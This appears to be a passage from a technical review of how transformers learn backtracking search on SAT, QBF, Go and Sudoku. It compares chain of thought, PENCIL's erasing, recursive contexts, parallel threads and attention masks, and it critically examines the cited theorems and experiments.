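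Finally, a transformer must be able to do all this, including comparing the two lengths. Yang and colleagues created a small programming language, FASP, whose programs correspond exactly to transformers of their idealized type, and wrote the procedure in it. Their theorem uses a single network for inputs of every size, whereas the theorem of Pan and colleagues needs a larger network for more variables. But it makes strong assumptions. As Yang and colleagues noted in the talk, the network computes with unlimited precision and attends only to the highest-scoring positions. It also receives each token's position as a plain number. The trained networks have none of these properties.

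Some Turing machine decides QBF with a polynomial amount of tape, so by the theorem PENCIL can decide it with a context of polynomial length. The same holds for every problem in PSPACE. Ordinary chain of thought of polynomial length can only decide problems in P, so if P ≠ PSPACE, erasing lets a model decide strictly more problems with a context of polynomial length.

### What erasing does not save

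The theorem shows that PENCIL saves memory, but not time. AI Singapore's account says that PENCIL can solve all computable problems "efficiently", which only means that it needs about as many steps and as much memory as a Turing machine would. Every known method for SAT and QBF takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. PENCIL needed about 40 seconds per formula for QBFs with ten variables. If the time only doubles with each added variable, 20 variables would take over eleven hours and 30 variables more than a year, although the context would still be short.

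Erasing can also slow the network down, because it deletes results that could have been reused. In rows 5 and 7 of the table above, for example, the network repeats a check whose result it has deleted, since all clauses of F are true when x1 is false, whatever x2 is. Sung and colleagues point out that such repetition can make PENCIL's running time exponential on problems where a solver with a table of earlier results needs only polynomial time. On knapsack problems with ten items, their external memory halved the generation time. With fewer than seven items, it made generation slower, because reading and writing the table also takes tokens.

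When x1 and x2 are both true, C1 and C2 contradict each other. A modern SAT solver that uses CDCL would learn the clause (¬x1∨¬x2) from this, while PENCIL keeps only the word `false`, which is less useful. The erasing rule would allow a learned clause as the answer, but PENCIL would have to pass it up at every return, or the next erasure would delete it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training finds the network whose existence it proves. Pan and colleagues' compiled network solved sizes where their trained networks failed, so training can miss a solution that a network is able to represent. PENCIL's trained networks erase at the end of each branch, because they learned to from the training data, whereas the strategy in the proof is to erase when the text has reached twice the length of its summary.

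PENCIL has to be trained on traces that already contain its special tokens. For SAT and QBF, a program can insert these tokens automatically because the solver's recursion determines where each call begins and ends. Sung and colleagues see the need for such annotated traces as a limit on both their own method and PENCIL, since no program can yet identify which thoughts are finished in open-ended reasoning.

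## Solving each branch in a separate context

PENCIL deletes a branch as soon as it has a result, but keeps unfinished branches in the context. When the network checks a clause four levels down in the search, it still reads the text of all the levels above. The recursive models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) solve each subproblem in its own context, without that text, and return only the answer.

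### One context per call

The network writes until it either makes a call or returns an answer. A call contains the text of a subproblem, q. A small program then sets the current context aside, opens a new one that contains only q, and lets the same network continue there. When the network returns an answer a, the program discards that whole context and adds a to the end of the context that made the call. With y for the text before the call and z for the work on the subproblem, the two steps are

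$$[\dots,\; y\ \text{call}(q)]\;\to\;[\dots,\; y,\; q], \qquad [\dots,\; y,\; z\ \text{return}(a)]\;\to\;[\dots,\; y\,a].$$

The brackets hold a stack of contexts, which are also called frames. The network sees only the last one.

For SAT, Yang, Srebro and Li made two changes. Every frame starts with the original problem, and after a return the calling frame keeps the subproblem next to its answer, so that the network can see what it asked. Inside a frame, the network notes the partial assignment, goes through the clauses and writes down what remains of each. It returns "yes" if all clauses are true and "no" if it finds a contradiction. Otherwise it makes a call with one more variable assigned. On F, trying "true" first, the run goes like this:

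| Frame | Assignment | What remains of C1, C2, C3 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | unchanged | call x1=T |
| 2 | x1=T | ¬x2∨x3, ¬x2∨¬x3, x2∨x3 | call x1=T, x2=T |
| 3 | x1=T, x2=T | x3, ¬x3, true | contradiction, return "no" |
| 2 again | x1=T | as before, followed by "x1=T, x2=T: no" | call x1=T, x2=F |
| 4 | x1=T, x2=F | true, true, x3 | call x1=T, x2=F, x3=T |
| 5 | x1=T, x2=F, x3=T | true, true, true | return "yes" |

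Frames 4, 2 and 1 then pass the "yes" upward.

The search state is now spread over the stack. Frame 4 doesn't record that setting x2 to true has failed, and the network doesn't need that information while it works there. If frame 4 had returned "no", the network would have continued in frame 2, where both failures would be recorded. At that point in the format of Pan and colleagues, the network had to search back through the text for the last open guess.

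A frame also stays short in a deep search. At any depth, it holds the original problem and one simplified copy, whereas PENCIL's SAT traces hold one copy of the formula for every open level. A frame is still always at least as long as the original problem.

### What depth adds in theory

Suppose that each context may only be polynomially long, with no limit on the number of contexts waiting in the stack. What a model can decide then depends on how deeply its calls can nest:

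| Method | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | P |
| PENCIL, or recursion to a constant depth | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | EXPTIME |

EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial p. It includes PSPACE, and researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this. P and EXPTIME are known to differ.

The jump comes from the size of the stack. At constant depth, the stack holds a constant number of frames of polynomial length, so an ordinary program can simulate the whole system in polynomial memory. Without a limit on depth, the stack can become exponentially large, and the network can use all of it if it can divide the computation into questions with short answers. Any computation can be divided this way. Suppose a Turing machine runs for T steps, and the question is which symbol is in cell p after step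 t. If the machine's head was on another cell just before that step, the symbol is the same as after step t−1. If the head was on cell p, the symbol is whatever the machine wrote there, which depends on its state and the symbol it read. Either way, a frame needs only the answers to a few questions about step t−1. Writing t and p in binary takes about log T tokens, so even for T = 2ⁿ a frame needs only about n tokens besides the input.

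Solving each branch in a separate context takes more time because the network, like PENCIL, has to repeat work whose results it no longer has. Yang, Srebro and Li bound the number of calls by a multiple of 4^T, which is about a trillion for a machine that runs for only 20 steps. A table of earlier answers would avoid the repetition, but the basic model doesn't include one. The theorem also doesn't count the storage needed for the suspended frames.

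Yang, Srebro and Li also prove that a more elaborate system, with several models, tools and its own rules for building prompts, can't decide any problem outside EXPTIME if each call uses a context of polynomial length and the tools are not too powerful.

Solving SAT and QBF doesn't require the extra power, since both are in PSPACE, which PENCIL already covers. Recursion could still help by shortening each context or making the steps easier to learn, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

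### SAT puzzles told as stories

The SAT experiment uses puzzles from *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made by turning formulas into short stories. Yang, Srebro and Li ran DPLL on the formulas, wrote the runs in their recursive format, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters.

Easy puzzles have 4 to 19 clauses, medium ones 20 to 30 and hard ones 31 to 50. The training set contained only easy and medium puzzles with at most 15 variables. The test used 100 new puzzles from each level, without a limit on variables. As the benchmark averages 36 variables per puzzle, many of the easy and medium test puzzles were probably also larger than anything in training. The table gives the share of correct final answers in percent, where guessing yields 50%:

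| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |

The model does better than chance on hard puzzles, but it gets more than a third of them wrong.

We can't tell from this table how much recursion contributes, because the recursive model was trained on these puzzles and on DPLL, while the other four models were only prompted. The right control would be the same Qwen model fine-tuned on the same runs written out as an ordinary chain of thought, and the paper doesn't include one for SAT. The table also leaves out the strongest prompted models. Wei and colleagues measured 89.4% for o4-mini and 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1 over the whole benchmark, while the recursive model's three scores average about 86%. (Even o4-mini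 got only 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles right.) An average of 86% is still good for a model with 3 billion parameters, but the scores count only final answers, and Yang, Srebro and Li report no check of the SAT traces.

### Three formats for the same Go proofs

Their second experiment has the controls that the first lacks. The task is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in 4×4 Go. Go is EXPTIME-complete on boards of arbitrary size, but on a board this small a program can compute the exact value of a position.

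The structure is close to that of a QBF. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. For a won position, the training trace proves that the first winning move in a fixed order wins. For a lost position, it goes through all legal moves. The trace is therefore a proof of the position's value, which the solver had already computed by working backwards from finished games. Yang, Srebro and Li left out positions where neither player can force a result.

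Three networks with the same small transformer architecture (3.18 million parameters) learned from the same proofs, each in a different format. The chain-of-thought network's context contains the whole proof so far. The PENCIL network also uses a single context, but each finished subproof in it is replaced by its result. In the recursive format, each board has its own context, and the parent context receives only "win" or "lose".

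| | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trace | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Exact trace, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right final label | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right final label and valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context | 16,356 tokens | 595 tokens | 54 tokens |

A trace counts as exact only if the network ranks the correct token first at every step, given the correct text before it. Such a network would also write the whole trace correctly by itself if it always picked its top-ranked token, so supplying the correct text does not make the test more lenient.

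In the ordinary test, PENCIL does no better than chain of thought, although its longest context is 27 times shorter. The chain-of-thought network could use up to 16,356 tokens of context in this test, which supports the suspicion that much of PENCIL's lead on SAT and QBF came from limiting the chain-of-thought network's context window. Recursion does better than both, so hiding the open branches seems to help in a way that deleting the finished ones does not.

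For the second row, the networks were trained on the 80,000 positions with the shortest proofs and tested on positions from the 20,000 with the longest. The average chain-of-thought trace grew from 677 to 6,956 tokens, and this extra length alone accounts for part of the drop in exact matches. If errors were independent and all traces had average length, chain of thought's 1.0% exact-match rate would correspond to about one error per 1,500 tokens, and recursion's 38.5% to about one per 10,000. By this rough measure, the recursive network makes about one-seventh as many errors per token.

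The frame lengths suggest why. In the recursive format, the average proof grew from 35 frames to 316, but the average frame grew only from 29 tokens to 31. The recursive network had to process nine times as many frames, each about as long as those it was trained on, whereas the chain-of-thought network had to process texts ten times as long as its training texts.

### Right labels without valid proofs

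All three networks get at least 96% of the final labels right, so most of these differences between formats don't show up in that row.

Yang, Srebro and Li therefore replayed the proofs. They let each network write freely on 256 positions and counted a correct label only if the written proof was valid, meaning that every move was legal, every returned value agreed with the solver, and every "win" or "lose" followed from the values below it. The appendix lists only the checks on moves and boards. If the program made only those checks, some faulty proofs got through. The chain-of-thought network gave about 248 correct labels, but about 39 of them came with invalid proofs. PENCIL gave about 15 correct labels with invalid proofs, and the recursive network gave 6.

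This is unusually direct evidence that the accuracy of final answers overstates how well a network carries out a procedure, because the network, positions and texts were the same and only the scoring changed. In each of those 39 runs, the network made a mistake somewhere but still gave the right answer. This is easy when there are only two possible answers, for instance when one of several subproofs is wrong but another already settles the value.

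The replay also shows that exact matching has the opposite bias, because a network that proves a different winning move from the solver's fails the match even if its proof is valid. PENCIL gave a valid proof and the right label in 90.6% of cases, but only 71.0% of its traces matched the solver's exactly. The two tests used different samples of positions, but that difference does not explain so large a gap. The 83% trace-match rate on SAT did not show whether PENCIL's deviations were legal, but on Go many of them evidently were.

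The replay covered only positions like those in training. On the longer proofs there are no figures for labels or for valid proofs.

### Why hiding text can help

Recursion shortens the text and also hides everything outside the current subproblem, and the Go experiment doesn't separate the two effects. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how hiding affects the rule a network learns. The networks evaluated nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), which is 7. One network saw the full trace of each evaluation, while the recursive network saw only the current frame. On new expressions of the same kind, the recursive network needed fewer training examples, but with enough data both were nearly perfect.

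They then trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested on longer ones:

| Trace length relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

At twice the training length, chain-of-thought accuracy is close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing a digit. Pan and colleagues saw a similar collapse on SAT formulas with more variables than those in training.

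Yang, Li and colleagues blame shortcuts, because a full trace contains many regularities that happen to hold in the training data, and some are easier to learn than the actual procedure. To test this, they planted such regularities. In one dataset, a value returned deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer. When they broke that link in the test, the chain-of-thought network still gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases and got 7.0% of the answers right. The recursive network, whose frame didn't contain the planted value, got 87.3% right. Across six such constructions, chain of thought scored between 0.3% and 14.7% and recursion between 86.0% and 99.7%.

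A short theorem describes the mechanism. It assumes that training finds the shortest rule that fits the data. Let Π(x) be the current frame in a full text x, and let f be a rule that reads full texts and fits the training data. If f is shorter than every rule that fits the data by reading frames alone, then some training text x satisfies

$$f(\Pi(x)) \neq f(x).$$

The network solves at least one subproblem correctly inside the long text but gets it wrong when it stands alone. Suppose instead that f gave the same output for every training text and for its frame. Then f would fit the data by reading frames alone, so it couldn't be shorter than every rule that does so.

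The planted tests favour recursion by design, because every planted signal lay outside the frame. Both networks could learn a shortcut inside the frame. A recursive network that is right on a frame in training is guaranteed to be right whenever that exact frame comes up again, whatever surrounds it, but the guarantee doesn't cover new frames.

On Go, many of the boards deep inside a long test proof may have occurred in training, because the training set for the length test contained about 80,000 × 35 = 2.8 million frames and a 4×4 board has at most 3¹⁶ ≈ 43 million arrangements of stones. In the SAT format, every frame starts with the original puzzle, so a new puzzle produces only new frames. Hard puzzles also have more clauses, which makes every frame longer. In the expression task, the recursive network dropped to 76.4% in the range where some frames were longer than any in training. Longer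 frames may also explain part of the fall from 95% on medium SAT puzzles to 64% on hard ones.

Two other groups report better generalization from other kinds of recursion. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use recursive calls to break up long inputs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce repeated passages, with calls limited to one level deep, and it generalized to longer inputs. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), the network itself recurses by running the same layers several times. Networks trained with more repetitions did better on problems that needed more steps than the training problems did, while ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not generalize to such problems.

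### Parallel branches that stop one another

A recursive model works on one branch at a time, but the network in *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) works on several in parallel threads, each with its own context. It controls the threads with four commands: start new threads, send a message, wait for messages, and stop.

For 3-SAT, the network was trained on a parallel version of DPLL. Each thread receives a simplified formula and applies unit propagation. If that doesn't determine whether the formula is satisfiable, the thread starts two others, one for each value of the next variable, and waits. On F, the first thread would start one thread for x1 false and one for x1 true. With x1 false no clauses remain, so that thread reports "satisfiable" at once. The first thread then stops with the same answer, and the program that manages the threads cancels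 the x1-true thread and any threads it has started. The search can therefore finish without first working through the contradiction under x1 and x2 true, which took up much of the earlier DPLL run.

Liu and colleagues compare this with two other formats. The serial format is ordinary DPLL in one context. In the fork-join format, the branches also run in parallel, but a thread waits for both of its branches before it continues. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 10,000 formulas with 8 to 20 variables and tested each format on 100 formulas per size. Some of the accuracies:

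| Variables | Message passing | Fork-join | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| 12 | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| 16 | 92% | 91% | out of context |
| 20 | 85% | 86% | out of context |

Message passing averages 91.6% over all 13 sizes and fork-join 91.1%, which is no real difference. From 8 to 12 variables, where all three formats fit into the context, the serial format is just as accurate. So parallel threads made larger formulas possible but didn't make the answers more reliable.

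Message passing had the lowest average waiting time at every size, and its advantage over fork-join was largest when one branch took far longer than the other. Stopping early helps only if some branch contains a solution, since every branch of an unsatisfiable formula has to finish. A shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean less computation, because the parallel version starts both branches, while a serial solver that succeeds with its first guess never explores the second.

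The test formulas were the same sizes as the training formulas, and accuracy measures only whether the network's final verdict, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, was correct. The network may be partly guessing these verdicts, because Liu and colleagues built the satisfiable formulas, but not the unsatisfiable ones, around a hidden assignment, which skews how often each variable appears negated. Training a network on verdicts alone would have shown how much this clue helps.

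Liu and colleagues also applied the method to Sudoku, with one thread for each cell, up to 625 per puzzle. They chose only puzzles that never require a guess, so the model never had to backtrack. When only one value remains possible for a cell, its thread sends that value to the threads in the same row, column and box. After training on 1,000 puzzles per size, the model solved 92% of 16×16 puzzles and 72% of 25×25 puzzles. The fork-join version solved 93% of 9×9 puzzles, but its contexts grew too long for training on larger grids. GPT-5 Pro, without tools or special training for the task, solved 4 of 20 puzzles at 25×25.

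## Whether the network follows the search state or the history of the search

A recursive network has to work from the current subproblem, because the rest of the search is not in its context. An ordinary transformer trained on whole traces can base its next step on the current search state or on the path that led to it. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two it uses. On 3-SAT, the network often changed its next step when only the history changed. A version that could not read earlier steps solved far more formulas, although parts of that comparison are less clear than they look.

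### Same state, same decision

On F, a solver can guess x1 true and then x2 true, or x2 true and then x1 true. Either way, it runs into the contradiction over x3 and has to backtrack. Phua and colleagues call this requirement state equivalence: two histories that reach the same search state call for the same decision to continue or backtrack. The histories can differ by much more than the order of two guesses. One run may have spent hundreds of steps in a failed branch before it reached a state that another run reached directly. (Which guess to undo does depend on the order, but in these experiments a program outside the network keeps track of that.)

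The experiments mostly concern what the paper calls reactive verification, which means deciding whether to backtrack after unit propagation has run. The right decision is to backtrack exactly when propagation has made a clause false or left a variable without a possible value. Recognizing a dead end before any contradiction appears is much harder, since that can itself require a search.

Training on whole traces doesn't force the network to make the same prediction for different histories that lead to the same state. The loss scores each token given all the text before it, and never compares the predictions for two such histories. With 50 variables, the same state probably seldom appears twice in the training set, so a rule based on the history can fit the data as well as one based on the state. The history also contains usable clues, because a solver with fixed heuristics may tend to backtrack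 after certain patterns of guesses. A perfect predictor would gain nothing from these clues, but a network with limited data may find them easier to learn than the rule based on the state.

These clues seem to be weak. A linear model fitted by Phua and colleagues predicted the solver's decisions correctly 81.6% of the time from features of the state alone and 83.0% of the time with features of the history added. A linear model can miss more complicated clues, though.

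### Facts scattered over the trace

A network can also fail because the search state is hard to recover from the trace. Phua and colleagues call this scattered retrieval and study it on a simpler task, where a transformer lists the nodes of a tree in the order that depth-first search visits them. Each time the search returns to a node, the network has to determine whether the search has already visited all of that node's children. In the plain format, the visits to those children are spread over the whole trace.

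If the network retrieves each of k facts correctly with probability r, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability

$$r^k.$$

With r = 0.99, that is 96% for 4 children, 53% for 64 and 28% for 128. The remedy, which the paper calls localization, is to list the visited children again at every return. This makes the trace much longer, increasing it from 455 to 7,402 tokens for a root with 64 children.

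Phua and colleagues report that accuracy on such trees follows this formula, with r estimated at four children, but other figures in their appendix fit it badly. With 64 children, the network eventually reached at least 99.9% even on plain traces. It needed about 20 passes through the training data to reach 99% on these, compared with fewer than 10 on localized traces. The formula then predicts an accuracy of at least 0.999², or 99.8%, at 128 children. But networks with extra memory tokens, which had solved the 64-child trees perfectly, got only 1.6% to 1.8% right at 128. So scattered facts slow learning and can prevent it, but independent retrieval errors don't explain the sudden collapse in accuracy.

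Localization has no effect on the second failure, which the paper calls history entanglement. In this failure, the path the search took still influences the network's decision, even though the whole state is written out next to that decision. To isolate this failure, all the main SAT experiments use traces that spell out the state at each step.

### Outside code and the attention mask

The SAT formulas have 50 variables and 200 clauses, a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.0. The generator builds each test formula around a hidden assignment, so all of them are satisfiable. The network is a transformer with six layers and about 6 million parameters, and it learned from 5,000 solver traces of roughly 30 decisions each.

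The network picks a variable and a value, or writes a token that means "backtrack". Outside code does the unit propagation, finds contradictions, returns to the right level after a backtrack and writes the new state into the text. The networks of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, carry out DPLL by themselves. A run counts as solved if it reaches a satisfying assignment within a token limit.

Each decision has its own block of text, which lists the open variables with any values that propagation has given them, shows the literals of one clause with their current values, and ends with the network's action. In an ordinary transformer, the tokens of a block can attend to the formula and all earlier blocks. Phua and colleagues add a fixed mask that lets these tokens attend only to the formula, 32 memory tokens that depend only on the formula, and the earlier tokens of their own block. The mask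 adds no parameters and leaves the training text and the loss unchanged.

With this mask, a token in the first layer collects information only from the formula and its own block. In every later layer, it reads only tokens under the same restriction. Its position number would still reveal how much text came before it, so the paper restarts the count at every block. Together, the mask and the restarted count isolate the prediction from the history, as recursion does with separate contexts, but the network can still learn from complete traces.

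### Solve rates with and without the history

Phua and colleagues tested the networks in two ways. With full history, each new block goes at the end of a growing text. With state only, the outside code deletes all earlier blocks before each decision, so the network gets the formula and the current state. The table shows the percentage of 200 formulas solved, with the spread over training runs:

| Network | Training data | Full history | State only |
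|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,000 traces | 16.5 ± 11.2 | 4.8 ± 1.2 |
| Masked transformer | 5,000 traces | 28.9 ± 1.9 | 93.4 ± 2.3 |
| Ordinary transformer | 5,000 single states | – | 69.3 ± 18.1 |
| Ordinary transformer | 100,000 single states | – | 93.0 ± 2.0 |
| Small network on state features | about 150,000 states | – | 99.2 ± 0.8 |

The last two rows show that the state contains enough information and that an ordinary transformer can learn to use it when trained on the state alone. The ordinary network trained on whole traces didn't learn this. Its score falls to 4.8% when the history is removed, and none of those runs reached the token limit, so nearly all ended early without a solution.

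That drop alone isn't conclusive, because in the training traces the block right after the formula is always the first one, where the search has hardly begun. A half-finished search in that position is unfamiliar input for the ordinary network, while the masked network has in effect trained only on such input. To check this, Phua and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with half of the earlier blocks randomly removed. It still solved just 3.8% when given only the state. This weakens the objection, although a state from deep in the search with no history at all would still have been rare in that training.

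The masked network's rise from 28.9% to 93.4% is odd because the network can't read the history in either test. Phua and colleagues attribute the difference to token positions beyond those seen in training. But positions can't exceed the training range if the count restarts at every block, and running out of tokens is at least as likely a cause. With full history, 70.3% of the masked network's runs hit the token limit, so fewer than 1% failed for any other reason. On graph colouring with 30 nodes, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased its score from 69.5% to 97%, while the ordinary network stayed at 68.5%. The 28.9% therefore probably reflects the token limit more than the quality of the network's decisions.

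A much simpler program that picks variables and values at random and backtracks at every contradiction solves 100% of these formulas when it uses the same outside code for propagation. So the formulas are easy once propagation is handled, and the solve rates mainly measure how much damage the network's own mistakes do. Phua and colleagues acknowledge this and present the benchmark as a diagnostic. Without the outside propagation, every network they tried solved almost none of the formulas.

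The ordinary network barely solved the task in either test, so its 16.5% is weak evidence of what it had learned. Graph colouring gives a better comparison. With 30 nodes and full history, the ordinary network solved 69.9% and the masked one 98.3%. With 50 nodes, the ordinary network fell to 0.2%, while the masked one still solved 96.2%.

### What the mask needs from the trace

If the network can't see earlier blocks, the current block has to contain everything it needs. When Phua and colleagues removed the values from the list of variables, the masked network solved only 4.7% of the SAT formulas. It did no better when the block listed the remaining clauses instead, as PENCIL's SAT traces do. That version is labelled "25 clauses", though the formulas start with 200, so some clauses may have been missing. The ordinary network, which could see the full history, solved 18.2% and 19.8% in these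 two formats, no worse than its 16.5% with the complete state. This suggests that it had made little use of the state when the text included it.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) shows the same dependence in models that act in simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, many decisions depend on something the model observed earlier. Deleting the history cut the accuracy of seven models from 45–94% to 7–24%. In BabyAI, a grid world where the current view largely determines the next step, the same models lost at most 2.3 points.

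A complete state doesn't guarantee that a model acts on it, either. In another test in that paper, the researchers edited one fact in a record so that the rules required a different action. One model answered 99.5% of the questions about the edited records correctly but changed its action in only 41% of cases.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, compared the two kinds of input in a much larger model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success instead of having it copy traces. One version received the initial puzzle and the list of its own moves, and the other received the current board:

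| Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial puzzle and past moves | 92.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Current board | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, and Futoshiki is a number grid with inequality signs. The gains are large, but the model given the list of moves never saw the board written out and had to reconstruct it. It may have failed because it had to retrieve information scattered across the moves, so its failure is weak evidence about entanglement.

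### Swapping the history

The transplant test is more direct. Phua and colleagues ran a solver with random choices and collected pairs of moments that had different histories but matched in written state, number of open guesses and whether there was a contradiction. They then compared the network's next action at the two moments in each pair.

| | Pairs | Ordinary: same action | Masked: same action |
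|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 28,420 | 71.4% | 100% |
| Graph colouring | 458 | 89.1% | 100% |

The masked network's 100% follows from its design and only confirms that the code works. The meaningful result is the ordinary network's 71.4%, which shows that its preferred action depended on irrelevant history in more than a quarter of the pairs.

Such swaps can measure entanglement exactly. Let f(s, H) be the probability of backtracking that the network assigns in state s after history H, and let H′ be a second history drawn independently for the same state. Then

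$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(s,H)\mid s)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,H)-f(s,H'))^2\big].$$

The left side is how much the prediction varies, on average, among histories that lead to the same state, and the right side is what a swap measures. They are equal because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

However, the 71.4% covers whole actions, including the choice of variable and value. The network might branch on x7 after one history and on x12 after another, and both moves may be legal. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the history changes the decision to backtrack, which is the decision that state equivalence concerns.

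A separate benchmark tests only that decision. It contains 1,314 SAT states, 113 of them with a contradiction, and each state comes with at least two histories. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the network rates a random state with a contradiction as more in need of backtracking than a random state without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | Ordinary, full history | Ordinary, state only | Masked, either way |
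|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.904 |
| Backtracks without a contradiction | 2.9% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Misses a contradiction | 51.0% | 98.6% | 53.6% |

The ordinary network makes this decision slightly better than the masked one when the history is present, and does much worse only when the history is removed. It therefore depends on the history, but this does no visible harm on the solver's own traces.

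Neither network is good at the task. These rates imply that the ordinary network with full history is right on about 93% of the states and the masked one on about 87%, while a program that always continued would be right on 91%. In an easier test with 30 variables, where a perfect oracle chose the variables, the masked network was right every time and the ordinary network averaged 68%.

The ordinary network is more accurate than the masked one on the solver's states but solves far fewer formulas. One likely reason is that the benchmark's histories come from a solver. When the network runs by itself, a few unusual choices can produce a history unlike anything in training. Its choice of variables and values also suffers. When Phua and colleagues let a perfect oracle detect all dead ends, the masked network solved every formula, but the ordinary one solved only 46%, with a spread of 38 percentage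 points between training runs.

### Which mistakes matter

The masked network solves 93.4% of the formulas although it misses half of the contradictions in the benchmark. That is possible because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs when a solution exists. Missing a dead end wastes time, but the solver can still find the solution later. Backtracking from a good state can cut off the solution for good. If a path to a solution has M branch points and the network wrongly backtracks at each with probability α, the path survives with probability

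$$(1-\alpha)^M.$$

Phua and colleagues added random mistakes to a perfect oracle and measured the solve rate. It did not fall when the oracle missed half of all dead ends. Wrong backtracks at 10% of the good states lowered it to 88.6%, and at 30% to 17.4%. A single solution path with 20 branch points would survive the 10% error rate only 12% of the time (0.9^20). The measured solve rate is much higher because most formulas have several solutions, so a search that loses one path can still follow another.

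On unsatisfiable formulas, the consequences of mistakes are reversed, since a network that backtracked at every step would always reach the right answer. The test contains only satisfiable formulas, so it doesn't measure whether either network could refute an unsatisfiable one.

Training networks to check their work may not fix such mistakes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) trained transformers with a few million parameters to check their own steps on Sudoku and multiplication, which improved their results. Reinforcement learning then made the networks check more often and score higher on problems like those they were trained on, but it did not genuinely reduce the errors in their checks.

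### More varied histories

Testing a model with two routes to the same state predates the SAT experiments. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The next turn the models predicted was legal almost 100% of the time. The researchers then took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both.

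A model trained on shortest paths did so in only 10% of cases, and one trained on random walks in 50%. This difference affected how well the models handled detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path model and stayed at 99% for the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues also explain why legal next steps are weak evidence. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

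More varied training histories therefore seem to help, though even random walks left half of the cases wrong. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the same idea to Sudoku traces. Its solver makes every choice at random, including the order of forced moves, so that the network can't rely on a fixed order. Phua and colleagues trained on a solver with fixed rules for choosing variables and values, which makes actions easier to predict from the history. Randomizing those choices would be a natural next test.

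### Trial and error on Sudoku

Giannoulis and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on whole search transcripts for Sudoku, and it learned to backtrack without a mask or outside propagation. It solved 98.9% of random puzzles. Each training transcript first fills in every cell that the basic rules determine. It then has a token marking that the rules are exhausted, the number of the current guess level, and a guess. After a contradiction, it has a "dead end" token, the number of the level to return to, and another value for the same cell.

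The transcript never repeats the full board. After the search returns to level 2, the network has to work out the state of the 81-cell board from the given cells and the moves made before that level, which are scattered through the text. It also has to ignore everything from the failed attempt, which is still visible. The level numbers help because they mark where the valid part of the text ends.

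The amount of training may explain much of the contrast with SAT. The Sudoku network is seven times as large as the SAT network and trained for 3 million steps with 32 new puzzles per step. It therefore saw about 96 million puzzles, while the SAT network learned from 5,000 traces. The networks of Pan and colleagues, which also read whole traces and mostly wrote legal ones, learned from 500,000 formulas. History entanglement could thus result largely from too little data. Training the ordinary SAT network on a hundred times as many whole traces would test this.

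Sudoku also needs less search. Giannoulis and colleagues found that 99.8% of their random puzzles need at most one guess. In these puzzles, filling in some cell correctly, a move they call a backdoor, lets the basic rules complete the rest. Guessing still matters, since an earlier transformer that learned human solving strategies without guessing solved only about 67% of random puzzles. But the search histories stay short if the network guesses well.

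The 99.1% score on the paper's second problem, 1-in-3 SAT, is less impressive than it looks because the problem is easy. The formulas have 25 variables and only 15 clauses. A random assignment satisfies a clause with probability 3/8, so even without a planted solution, a formula would have on average 2²⁵ × (3/8)¹⁵ ≈ 14 solutions. In the printed transcript, the solver makes six guesses and none fails.

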